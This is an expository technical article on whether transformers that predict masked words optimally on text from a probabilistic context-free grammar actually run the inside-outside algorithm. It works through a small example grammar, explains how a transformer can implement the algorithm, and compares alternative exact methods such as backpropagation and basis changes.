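# Does Bayes-optimal masked-token prediction on PCFG data imply inside-outside computation?

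## Probabilistic grammars, the inside-outside algorithm and the optimal predictor

A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) is a set of rewriting rules with probabilities attached. It generates sentences together with trees that show how the words group into phrases. PCFGs are a standard simplified model of natural language, and researchers also use them to produce artificial text for training neural networks. When an experimenter hides a word in a sentence generated by a known grammar, the grammar determines the exact probability of each word that could fill the gap. The inside-outside algorithm, which dates from 1979, computes these probabilities, so the experimenter can compare a network's predictions with the best possible ones.

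On its way to an answer, the inside-outside algorithm computes how probable each kind of phrase is at each place in the sentence. If a network's predictions match the best possible ones, or nearly do, it does not immediately follow that the network computes these phrase probabilities or runs the algorithm, because different methods can give the same answers. For example, one sorting program swaps neighbouring items until none is out of order, while another splits the list, sorts the halves and merges them, and both produce the same sorted list. There is also an intermediate case, in which a network holds the phrase probabilities in its internal states but might have reached them by another route or make no use of them.

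### Grammars, trees and spans

A PCFG has words and grammar symbols. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) divides the grammar symbols into two kinds. A preterminal rewrites to a word, by a rule of the form A → w. Every other symbol rewrites to a pair of symbols, by a rule of the form A → B C. Grammars whose rules all have one of these two forms are in Chomsky normal form. Each rule has a probability, and the probabilities of the rules for each symbol sum to 1. To generate a sentence, one starts from a special root symbol and keeps replacing symbols, drawing each rule according to its probability, until only words remain. The grammar is context-free because a symbol's neighbours don't affect which rule replaces it.

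A parse tree records those replacements. Collins, in *The Inside-Outside Algorithm*, uses the sentence "the woman saw him". The root S rewrites to a noun phrase and a verb phrase, the noun phrase to a determiner and a noun, the verb phrase to a verb and a pronoun, and each of these last four symbols, the preterminals, to a word. A span is a stretch of consecutive words, from position i to position j. The tree can be written as a set of labelled spans, in which S covers words 1 to 4, the noun phrase 1 to 2, the verb phrase 3 to 4, and each preterminal a single word. The tree's probability is the product of the probabilities of its seven rules.

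Many sentences have more than one tree. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) gives the example "I saw him with the binoculars", where either the watcher or the man may have the binoculars. The probability of a sentence, written Z, is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all its trees. The number of trees can grow exponentially with the length of the sentence, so adding up their probabilities one at a time soon becomes impractical.

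### What the best predictor is

In masked-token prediction, a training program hides a word (or token, the unit of text the network handles) and the network outputs a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The language models BERT and RoBERTa were trained this way. Their training typically hides about 15 per cent of the words at a time, but a single hidden word is enough to show the main idea.

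The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. If the hidden word turns out to be w and the network gave it probability q(w), the loss is −log q(w): zero for a certain and correct guess, and very large for a word that the network had all but ruled out. Take one fixed context, meaning the visible words and the position of the gap, and let p(w) be the true probability of each word there. The expected loss splits into two parts:

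$$-\sum_w p(w)\log q(w) \;=\; -\sum_w p(w)\log p(w) \;+\; \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The first part is the entropy of the true distribution, which does not depend on q. The second part, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is never negative. Its negative is the sum of p(w) log(q(w)/p(w)) over the words with p(w) > 0. Since log x ≤ x − 1, this sum is at most the sum of q(w) − p(w) over the same words, which cannot exceed zero because p and q each add up to 1 over all words. Equality in log x ≤ x − 1 holds only at x = 1, so the divergence is zero only when q(w) = p(w) for every word.

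The true conditional distribution is therefore the only minimiser, and a predictor that returns it in every context is Bayes-optimal. Its loss is usually above zero, because the hidden word is often uncertain even to someone who knows the grammar. This minimum loss is the conditional entropy, and Parley uses it as the benchmark for networks that predict the last word of a sentence.

The result fixes q in every context that the grammar can produce, but places no constraint on q in other contexts. The formula also doesn't depend on how a network computes q.

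### The inside and outside recursions

Baker introduced the inside-outside algorithm in 1979 to train grammars from text for speech recognition. He wanted it to tolerate any degree of ambiguity in the grammar, because natural language is often ambiguous. The algorithm fills a chart, a table with two numbers for every combination of span and symbol, instead of listing the parse trees one by one.

The inside probability α(A,i,j) is the probability that symbol A generates exactly the words from i to j. For a single word this is just the probability of the rule that produces it, α(A,i,i) = P(A → wᵢ). For a longer span,

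$$\alpha(A,i,j)=\sum_{A\to BC}\;\sum_{k=i}^{j-1}P(A\to BC)\,\alpha(B,i,k)\,\alpha(C,k+1,j)$$

The outer sum runs over the rules that could rewrite A. The inner sum runs over the positions k where the span could split, with the left child B covering the words up to k and the right child C covering the rest. Each term needs only inside probabilities of shorter spans, so the algorithm works from single words up to the whole sentence. The last entry, for the root over all n words, is the sentence probability Z.

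The outside probability β(A,i,j) is the probability of generating everything outside the span, with A standing in its place. Over the whole sentence there is nothing outside, so β is 1 for the root and 0 for every other symbol. For all smaller spans,

$$\beta(A,i,j)=\sum_{B\to CA}\;\sum_{k=1}^{i-1}P(B\to CA)\,\alpha(C,k,i-1)\,\beta(B,k,j)\;+\;\sum_{B\to AC}\;\sum_{k=j+1}^{n}P(B\to AC)\,\alpha(C,j+1,k)\,\beta(B,i,k)$$

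The formula has two double sums because A may be either child of its parent B. In the first, A is the right child, its sibling C covers the words from k to i − 1, and the parent covers k to j. In the second, A is the left child, its sibling covers the words from j + 1 to k, and the parent covers i to k. The parent's span is wider than A's in both cases, so this pass works downwards from the whole sentence to single words. It also needs the siblings' inside probabilities, so the inside pass comes first.

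Collins explains why the two numbers belong together by cutting a tree in two. Take "the dog saw the man in the park", in a tree where a noun phrase covers words 4 and 5. Remove that phrase and two trees remain: one over "the man", and one whose leaves are "the dog saw", the bare noun-phrase symbol, and "in the park". Any tree of the first sort fits any tree of the second sort, so the sum over all combinations factors into a product. Hence α(A,i,j) × β(A,i,j) is the total probability of all trees for the sentence in which A covers the span. Dividing by the sentence probability gives the span marginal, the posterior probability that A covers the span once the sentence is known:

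$$P(A\text{ covers }i\ldots j\mid \text{sentence})=\frac{\alpha(A,i,j)\,\beta(A,i,j)}{Z}$$

Notation varies between papers. Zhao and colleagues write μ = αβ and call it the marginal probability, without dividing by Z. Strictly, their μ is the joint probability of the sentence and the labelled span. The difference matters less in their experiments, because they divide each span's score by the largest score in the sentence, which is always that of the root over the whole sentence and equals Z. Eisner (2016), in *Inside-Outside and Forward-Backward Algorithms Are Just Backprop*, does divide by Z but swaps the letters, using β for inside and α for outside.

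The running time of the inside-outside algorithm grows with the cube of the sentence's length. A sentence of n words has n(n + 1)/2 spans, and there are (n³ − n)/6 ways to choose a span and a point at which to divide it. For 25 words, the average length in the data of Zhao and colleagues, there are 2,600 such combinations, and the algorithm computes a product for each one under every applicable rule. By comparison, a 25-word sentence has about 1.3 trillion possible binary trees, not counting the different ways to label their phrases. Eisner gives the running time as O(n³|G|), where |G| is the number of rules with non-zero probability.

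### The three-word grammar

A grammar small enough to work by hand shows all the quantities at once. It has two words, a and b, and every sentence is three words long:

- S → Pa Ra (0.5), or Pb Rb (0.5)
- Ra → Pa Pa (0.64), Pa Pb (0.16), Pb Pb (0.16), or Pb Pa (0.04)
- Rb → Pb Pb (0.64), Pb Pa (0.16), Pa Pa (0.16), or Pa Pb (0.04)
- Pa → a (1)
- Pb → b (1)

Pa and Pb are the preterminals. Ra and Rb generate the last two words, and Rb is Ra with "a" and "b" exchanged. A sentence that starts with "a" tends to continue with "a". For example, "a a a" has probability 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32, while "a b a" has probability 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02.

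Suppose the middle word is hidden and a network sees "a ? a". The inside probability of each preterminal at the gap is 1, because each is certain to produce some word there. The recursions give the rest of the chart. The outside pass starts with β = 1 for S over the whole sentence. The first word is a, so S must have rewritten to Pa Ra, and Ra over words 2 to 3 gets β = 0.5. The third word is also a, so Ra must have rewritten to Pa Pa or Pb Pa. The first rule puts Pa at the gap with β = 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32, and the second puts Pb there with β = 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02.

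| Span | Symbol | Inside α | Outside β | α × β | Span marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1 | Pa | 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 1–1 | Pb | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| 2–2 | Pa | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 16/17 |
| 2–2 | Pb | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1/17 |
| 3–3 | Pa | 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 3–3 | Pb | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| 1–2 | Ra | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1–2 | Rb | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2–3 | Ra | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 1 |
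| 2–3 | Rb | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1–3 | S | 0.34 | 1 | 0.34 | 1 |

Every other entry in the chart is zero. The total for S, 0.34, is the probability of the visible words, an a in first and third place with anything between them. The two Rb rows show why the outside pass is necessary. The last two words alone could have come from Rb, so its inside probability is 0.32, and only the first word of the sentence rules Rb out.

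The prediction needs just the two entries at the gap. Zhao and colleagues give the general formula, in which both sums run over preterminals:

$$P(w\mid\text{visible words})=\sum_A P(A\to w)\,\frac{\beta(A,i,i)}{\sum_B\beta(B,i,i)}$$

Here it yields a with probability 0.32/0.34 = 16/17 ≈ 0.941 and b with probability 1/17. For "a ? b", both outside probabilities are 0.08, so the best prediction gives each symbol probability 1/2.

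A predictor that looks only at the word to the left of the gap has a higher expected loss than the optimal predictor. After an a, the second word is a with probability 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, so this predictor always assigns probability 0.8 to a repetition. For "a ? a" its expected loss is 0.305, in natural logarithms, against 0.224 for the optimal predictor. Averaged over all contexts with the middle word hidden, the losses are 0.500 and 0.374. Its top choice is always a most likely word, so it differs from the optimal predictor only in the probabilities it assigns.

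The chart is not the only way to get the optimal prediction. One can compute the probabilities of the full sentences "a a a" and "a b a" and divide the first by their sum, which gives 0.32/(0.32 + 0.02), the same 16/17. This takes one inside pass per candidate word and no outside pass. One can also store the answers. With three positions for the gap and four settings of the remaining words, a list of twelve predictions is a Bayes-optimal predictor for the whole grammar. Such a list is infeasible for a grammar of realistic size, but it shows that optimal outputs alone cannot prove that a predictor computes a chart.

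Eisner describes another method, closer to the original algorithm. Let x and y be the inside probabilities of Pa and Pb at the gap. The inside pass then computes the total for S as 0.32x + 0.02y, and the outside probabilities are the rates at which this total changes with x and with y. Backpropagation, which neural-network software uses to compute such rates during training, therefore produces the outside probabilities without a separate outside recursion in the code. Whether this counts as a different algorithm depends on how finely one distinguishes algorithms.

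The example is also easier than the general problem because all its trees have the same shape. The last two words always form a phrase, so the predictor doesn't have to work out where the phrases are. For grammars of that kind, *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) identifies the Bayes-optimal algorithm as belief propagation, which passes probabilities up and down a tree of known shape. Parsing in the full sense also involves working out the shape when it is uncertain, as in the binoculars sentence.

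### Determined, encoded, used

Saying that a network "computes" a span marginal can mean at least three things, each requiring different evidence. One example of a span marginal is the probability, 1/17, that Pb covers the gap in "a ? a".

The quantity is *determined* if it follows from the predictor's input-output function. Here it does, because Pb always produces b and nothing else does, so the probability of Pb equals the probability that the predictor gives to b. This can be shown mathematically, without examining any network. It is much less clear whether the probabilities of larger phrases are determined, since string-equivalent grammars, which give every sentence the same probability, may assign different trees.

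The quantity is *encoded* if someone can read it from the network's internal states. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict the quantity from those states. If a probe returns about 1/17 for "a ? a" and does as well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the states contain the information in a form the probe can extract.

The quantity is *used* if the network's output causally depends on it. An experimenter can test this with an intervention, changing the part of the internal state that represents 1/17 so that it represents one half, and checking whether the predicted probability of b rises to match.

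A successful probe for span marginals does not show that the network uses them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their trained networks may run the inside-outside algorithm or an approximation to it, but may also rely on "some mechanism far from the Inside-Outside algorithm" whose states happen to contain the marginals. Even showing that a network uses the marginals would not prove that it runs the full algorithm, because it could depend on a few of them without building the chart that normally yields them.

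### Three views

On the first view, optimal prediction leads networks to inside-outside computation. Zhao and colleagues prove that the inside-outside algorithm attains the lowest possible loss on masked text from a PCFG, and they suggest that training on such text favours the algorithm or the quantities it computes. Parley reports that inside-outside structure emerges in stages as a network trains.

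The second view is that optimality determines the predictions but not how they are computed, since every procedure with the same outputs has the same loss, whether or not it builds a chart.

According to the third view, trained networks mostly use shortcuts, computations that give right or nearly right predictions on the data without the general parsing procedure. Parley's networks do something similar early in training, when they predict from statistics of two or three neighbouring words.

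## The view that optimal prediction leads a network to inside-outside

The case for this view starts with proofs by Zhao and colleagues that the inside-outside algorithm makes the best possible predictions of hidden words, and that a transformer, the kind of network used in BERT and most other language models, can carry out the algorithm. Neither proof concerns training, so supporters also argue that all but the smallest grammars generate so many sentences and trees that a trained network could hardly predict well without reusing partial results, as inside-outside does.

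### Why the algorithm predicts optimally

The optimality result is Theorem 3.3 of Zhao and colleagues. Only the true conditional distribution minimizes the loss, so we need only show that the algorithm yields this distribution. Here, word i is the hidden word and x denotes the visible words.

In any parse tree, exactly one preterminal stands directly above position i. The probability of a word w at the gap is therefore a sum over the preterminals that could stand there:

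$$P(w\mid x)=\sum_A P(A\text{ at }i\mid x)\;P(w\mid A\text{ at }i,\;x)$$

Because the grammar is context-free, the choice of rule that replaces the A above the gap doesn't depend on the rest of the tree. The factor P(w | A at i, x) therefore equals P(A → w).

The factor P(A at i | x), the posterior probability of A, is the outside probability β(A,i,i) divided by its sum over all preterminals. The outside probability is the joint probability of the visible words and of A at the gap, so the sum is the total probability of the visible words.

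The prediction is therefore the sum of P(A → w) over the preterminals, each weighted by its share of the total outside probability at the gap. This formula gave 16/17 for "a ? a" in the three-word grammar. The grammar contains the rule probabilities and the outside pass computes every β, which completes the proof for one hidden word. The total must include only preterminals, because a phrase symbol can have a positive outside probability at a single position even though it never produces a single word. Including it would make the predicted probabilities add up to less than 1.

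The algorithm can handle the missing word because the outside probabilities at the gap depend only on inside probabilities of spans that exclude the gap. The values entered in the chart for the hidden word therefore don't affect the prediction. Parley, who hides the last word of each sentence, enters the same value for every word in the vocabulary.

Not every parsing algorithm predicts this well. Zhao and colleagues point out that CYK, another standard chart parser, has no explicit connection to masked prediction. A parser that kept only the most probable tree would put Pa at the gap in "a ? a" and predict a with certainty. The hidden word is b one time in 17, and the loss is then infinite. The optimal prediction averages over competing analyses, weighted by their probabilities, and inside-outside computes those weights.

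### Several hidden words

Real training hides several words of a sentence at once. Zhao and colleagues reduce this case to ordinary parsing by adding a mask word to the grammar. If training hides each word independently with probability m, then in the enlarged grammar every preterminal A produces the mask word with probability m and an ordinary word w with probability (1 − m)P(A → w). This grammar generates masked sentences with the same frequencies as training. Each masked sentence is a sentence of the enlarged grammar, so inside-outside runs on it unchanged.

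At a hidden position, every preterminal has the same inside probability, m, so the posterior probability of each preterminal is still proportional to its outside probability. Whether a word is hidden also doesn't depend on which word it is, so the original word still follows P(A → w), and the formula still holds.

Take "a ? ?" in the three-word grammar, with m = 0.15. The outside probability of Ra over the last two words is 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425. For the middle position,

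$$\beta(P_a,2,2)=0.425\times(0.64+0.16)\times0.15=0.051$$

$$\beta(P_b,2,2)=0.425\times(0.16+0.04)\times0.15=0.01275$$

The prediction is a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2, and the masking rate cancels out. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.68 for a in third place. Multiplying the two predictions would give 0.544 for "a a", but the pair's true probability is 0.64. The predictor is still optimal because the loss scores each gap separately.

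### How a transformer can run the algorithm

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each position in the sentence, and revises them in a series of layers. Attention heads pass information between positions. For two positions i and j, a head multiplies numbers from one embedding by numbers from the other, weights the products and adds them up. The result is the attention score, which normally determines how much information position i takes from position j.

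The inside recursion has the same form. Each term multiplies the probability of a rule by two inside probabilities, one for a left child that starts at i and one for a right child that ends at j. If the embedding at every position stores the inside probabilities of the spans that start or end there, a head whose weights are the probabilities of the rules for A can produce α(A,i,j) as its score for i and j. Zhao and colleagues build their transformers on this correspondence.

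Let N be the number of grammar symbols and L the greatest sentence length. In the construction for their Theorem 3.1, the initial embedding of a word w holds P(A → w) for every preterminal, along with a marker for the word's position. The layers then work through the chart one span length at a time:

- Layers 1 to L − 1 compute inside probabilities, first for all two-word spans, then for all three-word spans, and so on up to the whole sentence.
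- Layer L sets the outside probability of the root to 1 and copies inside probabilities to neighbouring positions, where the outside recursion needs them.
- Layers L + 1 to 2L − 1 compute outside probabilities, from spans of L − 1 words down to single words.

The construction lets only positions a fixed distance apart interact within a layer. It adds a large negative number to the attention scores of all other pairs, then applies a function that turns negative numbers into zero. Each head therefore connects a position to a single other position, which is called hard attention. An inside layer needs two heads for every symbol, because each inside probability goes into the embeddings at both ends of its span. An outside layer needs four, because the outside recursion also has separate sums for the symbol as a left child and as a right child. The transformer has 2L − 1 layers with 4N heads each,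 and embeddings of (4N + 1)L numbers.

For the three-word grammar, which has five symbols, this means five layers of 20 heads and embeddings of 63 numbers. In "a ? a", with the inside probabilities at the gap set to 1, the layer-1 head for Ra combines positions 2 and 3. The rule Ra → Pa Pa contributes 0.64 and Ra → Pb Pa contributes 0.04, for a total of 0.68, which is the inside probability of Ra over the last two words. Layer 4 computes Ra's outside probability, 0.5, and layer 5 computes 0.32 for Pa and 0.02 for Pb at the gap.

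The construction in Theorem 3.2 needs N heads per layer instead of 4N. It uses the distance between positions instead of a marker for each position, and it stores each inside probability only where the span ends and each outside probability only where the span starts. To compute the inside probability of a span that ends at i, position i attends to every position j at which the span could split. Position j holds the value for the left child, which ends there, and position i holds the value for the right child. The head sums the scores over all j. In the outside layers, the head attends to positions to the left of the span when A is a right child and to the right when A is a left child, so one head can compute both sums. The embeddings shrink to 2NL + 1 numbers. For the three-word grammar, this gives five heads per layer and embeddings of 31 numbers.

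A realistic grammar still requires a very large network. Zhao and colleagues use a grammar of English with 1,600 symbols. For 25-word sentences, the smaller construction needs about 50 layers with 1,600 heads each, and 80,000-dimensional embeddings. BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and 768-dimensional embeddings. Zhao and colleagues therefore also design an approximate version with 15 heads per layer.

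### What the existence proofs add

The constructions answer the objection that transformers might be unable to run inside-outside. They also make the view more specific by describing a network that holds every inside and outside probability in its embeddings, where a probe could look for them. Adding a final step that converts outside probabilities into word probabilities gives a transformer that reaches the lowest possible loss by running the algorithm.

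These results do not show that training finds such a transformer, and Zhao and colleagues call them "existential". In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) defend a similar view for networks that predict the next word. They also note that a transformer running a parsing algorithm could attain the minimum loss, but they find its mere existence "not entirely satisfactory" and ask whether 100,000 steps of standard training would produce one.

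The constructions also work only up to a fixed sentence length, because the number of layers grows with L. Some such limit is probably unavoidable. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* that standard conjectures in complexity theory imply that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can recognise every context-free language. Recognising a language means deciding, for sentences of any length, whether a given grammar can generate them.

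They prove that a transformer can recognize whether a sentence of length n is grammatical if it repeats some of its layers a number of times proportional to log n and the input contains on the order of n⁶ extra blank symbols. Where no sentence has more than one tree, n³ blank symbols are enough, with somewhat more repetition. The transformer only decides grammaticality and computes no probabilities. It cuts trees into pieces of roughly equal size, which shows that parsing does not need a separate layer for every span length.

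### The argument from economy

A network could in principle predict optimally by storing answers, as the list of twelve predictions does for the three-word grammar, or by working through every possible tree one at a time. The argument from economy is that both methods become impractical for larger grammars, which leaves methods that reuse computations across sentences and across trees.

Parley's experiments use a small grammar with three levels of rules. Each symbol rewrites to two or three symbols on the next level down, so sentences have between 8 and 27 words. One level of rules allows two tree shapes. Each further level puts two or three of the existing shapes side by side under a new root, which gives 2² + 2³ = 12 shapes for two levels and 12² + 12³ = 1,872 for three. A fourth level would bring the number to about 6.6 billion.

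The number of sentences is larger still. In the tree shape where every symbol rewrites to three others, there are eight possible root symbols and 13 branching points, and each symbol has 16 rules of this kind, so this shape alone accounts for 8 × 16¹³, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁶, sentences. Because the vocabulary has eight words, a stored list of predictions for the last word would need at least 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries for this shape.

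Training covers a tiny fraction of these sentences. Parley trains on 128 new sentences per step, or about 268 million by the last checkpoint he analyses, at step 2,097,152. When the training text mixes all shapes, only about one sentence in 8,000 has the all-ternary shape, or roughly 33,000 in total. Yet his six-layer networks come close to the optimal loss on sentences of this shape that he held out of training. Memorisation can't explain that result, so the networks must have learned regularities that recur across sentences, and the grammar's rules are the obvious candidates.

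Allen-Zhu and Li extend the argument to grammars whose sentences can be 729 words long. They estimate that the hardest of these grammars generates more than 10⁸⁰ different sentences. Given the first 50 words of a new sentence, their networks usually complete it grammatically. They chose grammars with a lot of local ambiguity, where a group of words may look like a phrase without being one. Even when the rules are known, deciding whether a sentence belongs to such a grammar typically requires dynamic programming, which solves each subproblem once and stores the result for reuse. In inside-outside, the subproblems are phrases. A possible phrase over words 4 to 6 may occur in many trees, but the algorithm computes its inside probability only once.

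The case against memorisation is stronger than the case against listing trees, at least for a grammar of Parley's size. The length of a sentence rules out most shapes. Of the 1,872 shapes, at most 267 have the same number of words, and the 27-word sentences in his test have only one possible shape. Going through 267 shapes is inefficient but possible. Sharing work between trees becomes important only with deeper grammars, which have far more shapes.

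The strength of the argument also depends on the text and the task. Allen-Zhu and Li rejected a grammar derived from English newspaper text as too easy for their purpose, because its sentences are short and not very ambiguous, and networks with only about 100,000 parameters learn it well. Zhao and colleagues base their experiments on a grammar of this type. Allen-Zhu and Li also expect masked prediction to require less parsing than next-word prediction, since a network may be able to fill a gap by matching patterns in the nearest 20 or so words. Two of the main sources for the view therefore disagree about how much parsing masked prediction requires.

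### From a sufficient algorithm to a bias in training

Directly after Theorem 3.3, Zhao and colleagues infer that training on PCFG text "enables implicit learning of the algorithm or its computed quantities", and they call this a conjecture. In their abstract, with probing results to support it, the claim becomes "an implicit bias of masked language modeling towards this algorithm". An implicit bias is a tendency of training to arrive at some solutions rather than others that have the same loss. Put together with the argument from economy, the reasoning runs as follows:

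1. On text from a PCFG, only the true conditional probabilities give the lowest possible loss. (Proved.)
2. Inside-outside computes these probabilities. (Proved, as Theorem 3.3.)
3. A large enough transformer can run inside-outside on sentences up to a given length. (Proved, as Theorems 3.1 and 3.2.)
4. Trained transformers come close to the lowest loss on grammars that generate far too many sentences to memorise. (Observed in experiments.)
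5. Such transformers must share work between sentences and, when the grammar is deep and ambiguous, between trees. (Plausible, but not proved.)
6. Among the methods that share work, training favours inside-outside or a method that computes the same quantities. (**Conjecture.**)
7. Therefore, a transformer that predicts nearly optimally computes inside and outside probabilities, or the span marginals that follow from them.

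The conclusion depends on premise 6, which Theorem 3.3 does not establish. The theorem shows that running inside-outside is sufficient for optimal prediction, but the conclusion needs something closer to the converse, that optimal prediction requires inside-outside or at least makes it likely. Every method with the same predictions has the same loss, so only the architecture, the training procedure or the limited amount of data can favor one over another. Premise 5 rules out fewer methods than it may appear to, since Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the number of ways to implement even a single dynamic program for parsing grows exponentially with sentence length.

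Later work sometimes treats the conjecture as settled. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* cites both groups as having shown that transformers "approximately implement the inside algorithm". *How transformers learn structured data* (2024) makes a similar inference for trees of fixed shape, where belief propagation computes the exact probabilities. It compares these with a trained transformer's predictions for a hidden symbol and takes the match as evidence of "an equivalence in computation". The comparison tests more than low loss because it includes uniformly generated sequences as well as sequences like those in training, and a method that only fitted the training distribution would not be expected to match the exact probabilities elsewhere. But it compares only outputs, so another exact method would also pass.

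Probes of trained networks support Premise 6 more directly, and the number of layers that training needs gives it some indirect support. Parley found that three-layer transformers reach the optimal loss when all sentences have the same tree shape. When the shapes vary, he could not get three layers to reach it, even with wider embeddings and about ten million training steps, but six layers did. The three extra layers would make room for a pass down the grammar's three levels after a pass up. Theorem 3.1 would use 53 layers for a 27-word sentence, so a six-layer network doing inside-outside would have to process all the spans at one level of the grammar together, as Parley's own version of the algorithm does. However, any other method that has to work out the tree's shape before predicting might also need the extra layers.

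## The view that optimality fixes the answers but not the algorithm

Every exact method reaches the same minimum loss, whatever it computes along the way. Storing answers and listing every tree both become impractical for large grammars, but ruling them out does not leave only inside-outside, because several other exact methods are efficient. Other grammars may generate the same sentences, but even for a single fixed grammar, these methods differ in which numbers they compute and in what order.

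### Trying every word in the gap

The simplest method puts each word of the vocabulary into the gap in turn and runs the inside pass on the completed sentence. If Z(w) is the probability of the sentence with w in the gap, then

$$P(w\mid x)=\frac{Z(w)}{\sum_v Z(v)}$$

where v runs over the vocabulary. This is how the totals 0.32 for "a a a" and 0.02 for "a b a" gave 16/17 in the three-word grammar. On the way to those totals, the two passes find inside probabilities of 0.64 and 0.04 for Ra over the last two words.

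This computation has no outside pass, and it never produces some of the numbers in the inside-outside chart for "a ? a". In the chart, Ra has an inside probability of 0.68 over the last two words, which is the sum of 0.64 and 0.04. Here those two numbers come from separate passes, and no step adds them or computes the span marginal of Ra.

Running a separate inside pass for each candidate word takes 10,000 passes with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, although the passes can share their results for every span that leaves out the masked word. In a 25-word sentence with the middle word masked, they can share results for 156 of the 325 spans.

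A version that needs less computation tries preterminals instead of words. It sets the inside probability of one preterminal at the gap to 1 and all the others to 0. The sentence total is then the outside probability of that preterminal, β(A,i,i), and the usual formula turns these values into word probabilities. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues restrict their English grammar to its 45 most frequent preterminals, which would mean 45 passes for each gap.

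In a transformer, this method would take fewer layers but more width. If the transformer tried every candidate at once, it could use only the inside layers of the construction by Zhao and colleagues and then compare the totals. For 25-word sentences, it would need 24 layers and a final comparison instead of 49 layers, but it would have to store a separate copy of many inside probabilities for each candidate.

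### Differentiating the sentence probability

Outside probabilities are also rates of change of the sentence probability Z, as Eisner explains, and backpropagation computes them with one rule. Each step of the inside pass adds a product to a running total. If a step adds y₁y₂ to x, and Z changes at rate r as x changes, then the step contributes r·y₂ to the rate for y₁ and r·y₁ to the rate for y₂.

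In "a ? a", the last step of the inside pass multiplies 0.5 by the inside probability of Pa over the first word, which is 1, and by the inside probability of Ra over the other two words. The derivative of Z with respect to Ra's inside probability is therefore 0.5. If x and y are the inside probabilities of Pa and Pb at the gap, Ra's inside probability is 0.64x + 0.04y. The derivatives of Z with respect to x and y are then 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32 and 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. These are the outside probabilities of the two preterminals, and the outside recursion computes them with the same multiplications.

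Backpropagation adds at most about twice as many operations as the inside pass uses, however large the vocabulary. A hand-written algorithm for the same marginals can be much slower. Eisner mentions one for a different type of grammar whose running time grew as n⁵, although its inside pass took only n³.

Eisner also describes a version that computes span marginals without any outside probabilities. After the inside pass, it works down from the root, dividing each phrase's probability among its possible expansions in proportion to their contributions to the phrase's inside probability. In "a ? a", S must rewrite to Pa Ra. The rule Ra → Pa Pa contributed 0.64 of Ra's inside probability of 0.68, so the span marginal of Pa at the gap is 0.64/0.68, or 16/17.

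Differentiation can also run upwards. Each chart entry then holds its inside probability and the derivatives of that probability with respect to x and y. In "a ? a", the derivatives are 0.64 and 0.04 in the entry for Ra over the last two words, and 0.32 and 0.02 in the entry for S. The prediction is ready when the upward pass ends. The 0.64 is the probability that Ra generates Pa followed by the word a, which is a phrase with a gap where the hidden word belongs. Inside-outside doesn't compute this quantity separately, because its outside probabilities always refer to the whole sentence.

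### Changing the basis

A third method keeps the order of the computation but changes the stored numbers. *PCFGs Can Do Better* (2021) writes the inside recursion with vectors, which suits graphics processors. The inside probabilities of all symbols over a span form one vector, α. The rule probabilities form a three-way table with an entry for every combination of parent, left child and right child. The vector for a span is the product of this table and the vectors of its two child spans, summed over all split points.

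Now choose any matrix M that has an inverse, and store Mα wherever the original stores α. Transform the rule table so that it undoes M on both children, applies the original rules and applies M to the result. For the outside probabilities, store the inverse transpose of M times β. When the algorithm combines the two vectors, the matrices cancel:

$$(M\alpha)^{\top}(M^{-1})^{\top}\beta=\alpha^{\top}M^{\top}(M^{-1})^{\top}\beta=\alpha^{\top}\beta$$

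The three-word grammar gives a 2-by-2 case. Let M act on the two preterminals and leave the other symbols alone:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad (M^{-1})^{\top}=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The chart now holds the sum and difference of the inside probabilities for Pa and Pb, instead of the two probabilities themselves. The vectors for "a ? a" change as follows.

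| Vector | Original (Pa, Pb) | Transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Inside, for the word a | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Inside, for the word b | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Inside, at the gap | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Outside, at the gap | (0.32, 0.02) | (0.17, 0.15) |

The rules for Ra change too. With the left child in the rows and the right child in the columns,

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.64&0.16\\0.04&0.16\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{becomes}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.09\\0.15&0.15\end{pmatrix}$$

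The third word is a, with the vector (1, 1), so the outside pass adds up each row of the new table and multiplies by 0.5, the outside probability of Ra. This gives the 0.17 and 0.15 at the gap. The vector for a combines them into 0.17 + 0.15 = 0.32, and the vector for b into 0.17 − 0.15 = 0.02. Normalizing these still gives predictions of 16/17 and 1/17.

The stored numbers, however, are no longer probabilities of Pa or Pb. The vector for the word b contains −1, and the two rules for S become four weights, one of which is −0.25. Multiplying the inside and outside vectors at the gap entry by entry used to give 0.32 and 0.02, which determine the two span marginals. It now gives 0.34 and 0, and only the sum is still right. Infinitely many other matrices would also work, though some would make the computation slower, because the running time depends on the number of rules with non-zero weight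 and mixing symbols tends to make zero weights non-zero.

The same trick works in many probabilistic models. *A Spectral Algorithm for Latent Junction Trees* (2012) applies it to networks of dependent variables, where an algorithm computes probabilities by passing messages from one part of the network to the next. Inserting a matrix and its inverse between two steps leaves the product unchanged, so the algorithm needs the model's parameters only up to an invertible transformation to compute correct marginals.

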